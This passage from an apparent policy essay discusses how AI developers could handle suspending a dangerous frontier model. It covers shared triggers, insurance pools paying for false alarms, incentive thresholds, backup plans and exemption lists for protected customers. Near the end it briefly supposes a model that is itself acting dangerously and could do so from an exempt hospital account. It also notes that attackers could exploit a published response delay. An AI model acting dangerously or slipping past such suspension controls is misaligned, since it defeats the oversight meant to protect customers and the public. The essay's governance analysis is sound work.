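O'Brien and colleagues want developers to share their triggers with governments and each other through channels such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That keeps the details away from most forgers, but customers also need to know when they might lose access to a model so that they can prepare.

If a company publishes the table but keeps secret the details that make a report credible, it should give the investigators a sealed copy of those details beforehand. The investigators can then check later whether the company followed its own rule.

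Even the table helps an attacker, because someone who knows about the 30-minute limit can send a message late on Friday, when nobody at the internet provider is likely to answer. Keeping enough people on duty at the company on weekends is a better response than hiding the limit from the customers and employees who would notice if staff ignored it.

### Who should pay for a false alarm?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest refunds or service credits for customers, on terms that vary by group. Contracts should also relax any promise of uninterrupted service in exceptional cases, so that a developer doesn't hurry a dangerous model back online to avoid a penalty. For larger losses, O'Brien and colleagues mention the mutual insurance clubs that shipowners run. AI developers could pay into a similar pool, which would cover part of a member's losses when it has to take a model offline.

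Such a pool could also correct a developer's incentives. In the bank case, the company's private threshold was 5%, compared with 1% for society, because the company would bear only $1 billion of the damage. If a pool paid 80% of the $50 million cost of suspending the model, the company would pay $10 million and its threshold would fall to 1%. If the pool paid the full cost, the company would be too willing to suspend.

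The pool should pay customers whenever the company followed its rule, whether or not the report proved true. If payment required proof of a false alarm, customers in an unresolved case would have to wait for evidence that might never arrive, and the company would benefit from proving that there had been no danger. People who report honestly should owe nothing, but anyone proven to have forged a report should be liable for the damage.

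A government that orders a suspension should pay for the resulting losses if a reviewer finds that officials didn't meet the standard of evidence. This would discourage careless orders, but it might also make officials hesitate when the danger is real. Limiting the payment to customers' direct losses would make such hesitation less likely.

### Should dependence on a model raise the threshold?

In the bank case, the threshold rose from 1% to 3% because hospitals and other customers lacked tested backups. Ignoring this would mean ignoring harm to patients. But if companies always allow for missing backups, the most widely used models become the hardest to stop, and a developer can protect its model by making customers dependent on it.

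It is better to reduce customers' dependence on a model beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues propose writing backup plans into contracts, so that safety-critical customers can fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff. After perhaps a year, a company could stop counting revenue that customers lost because they ignored this requirement, but it should still count injuries to patients, who had no say in the contract. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that in much larger emergencies, where responders might have to shut down power grids, officials are more likely to authorize drastic action if they know that society can cope with it.

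The rules could list customers who would keep access during a suspension. Huynh and colleagues check their list of protected addresses twice, the second time just before blocking an address, so that one added during the investigation isn't blocked. A hospital could be protected the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable and then lost access to it, could have been on such a list from the start.

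Exemptions work well when the danger comes from strangers misusing a model, but attackers may target the exempt accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company considers sparing approved customers but cuts off everyone after realizing that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Exemptions make little sense when the model itself may be acting dangerously, since it could do so from a hospital's account as easily as from any other. In that case the hospital should get the older model, if engineers have reason to think it doesn't have the same fault.
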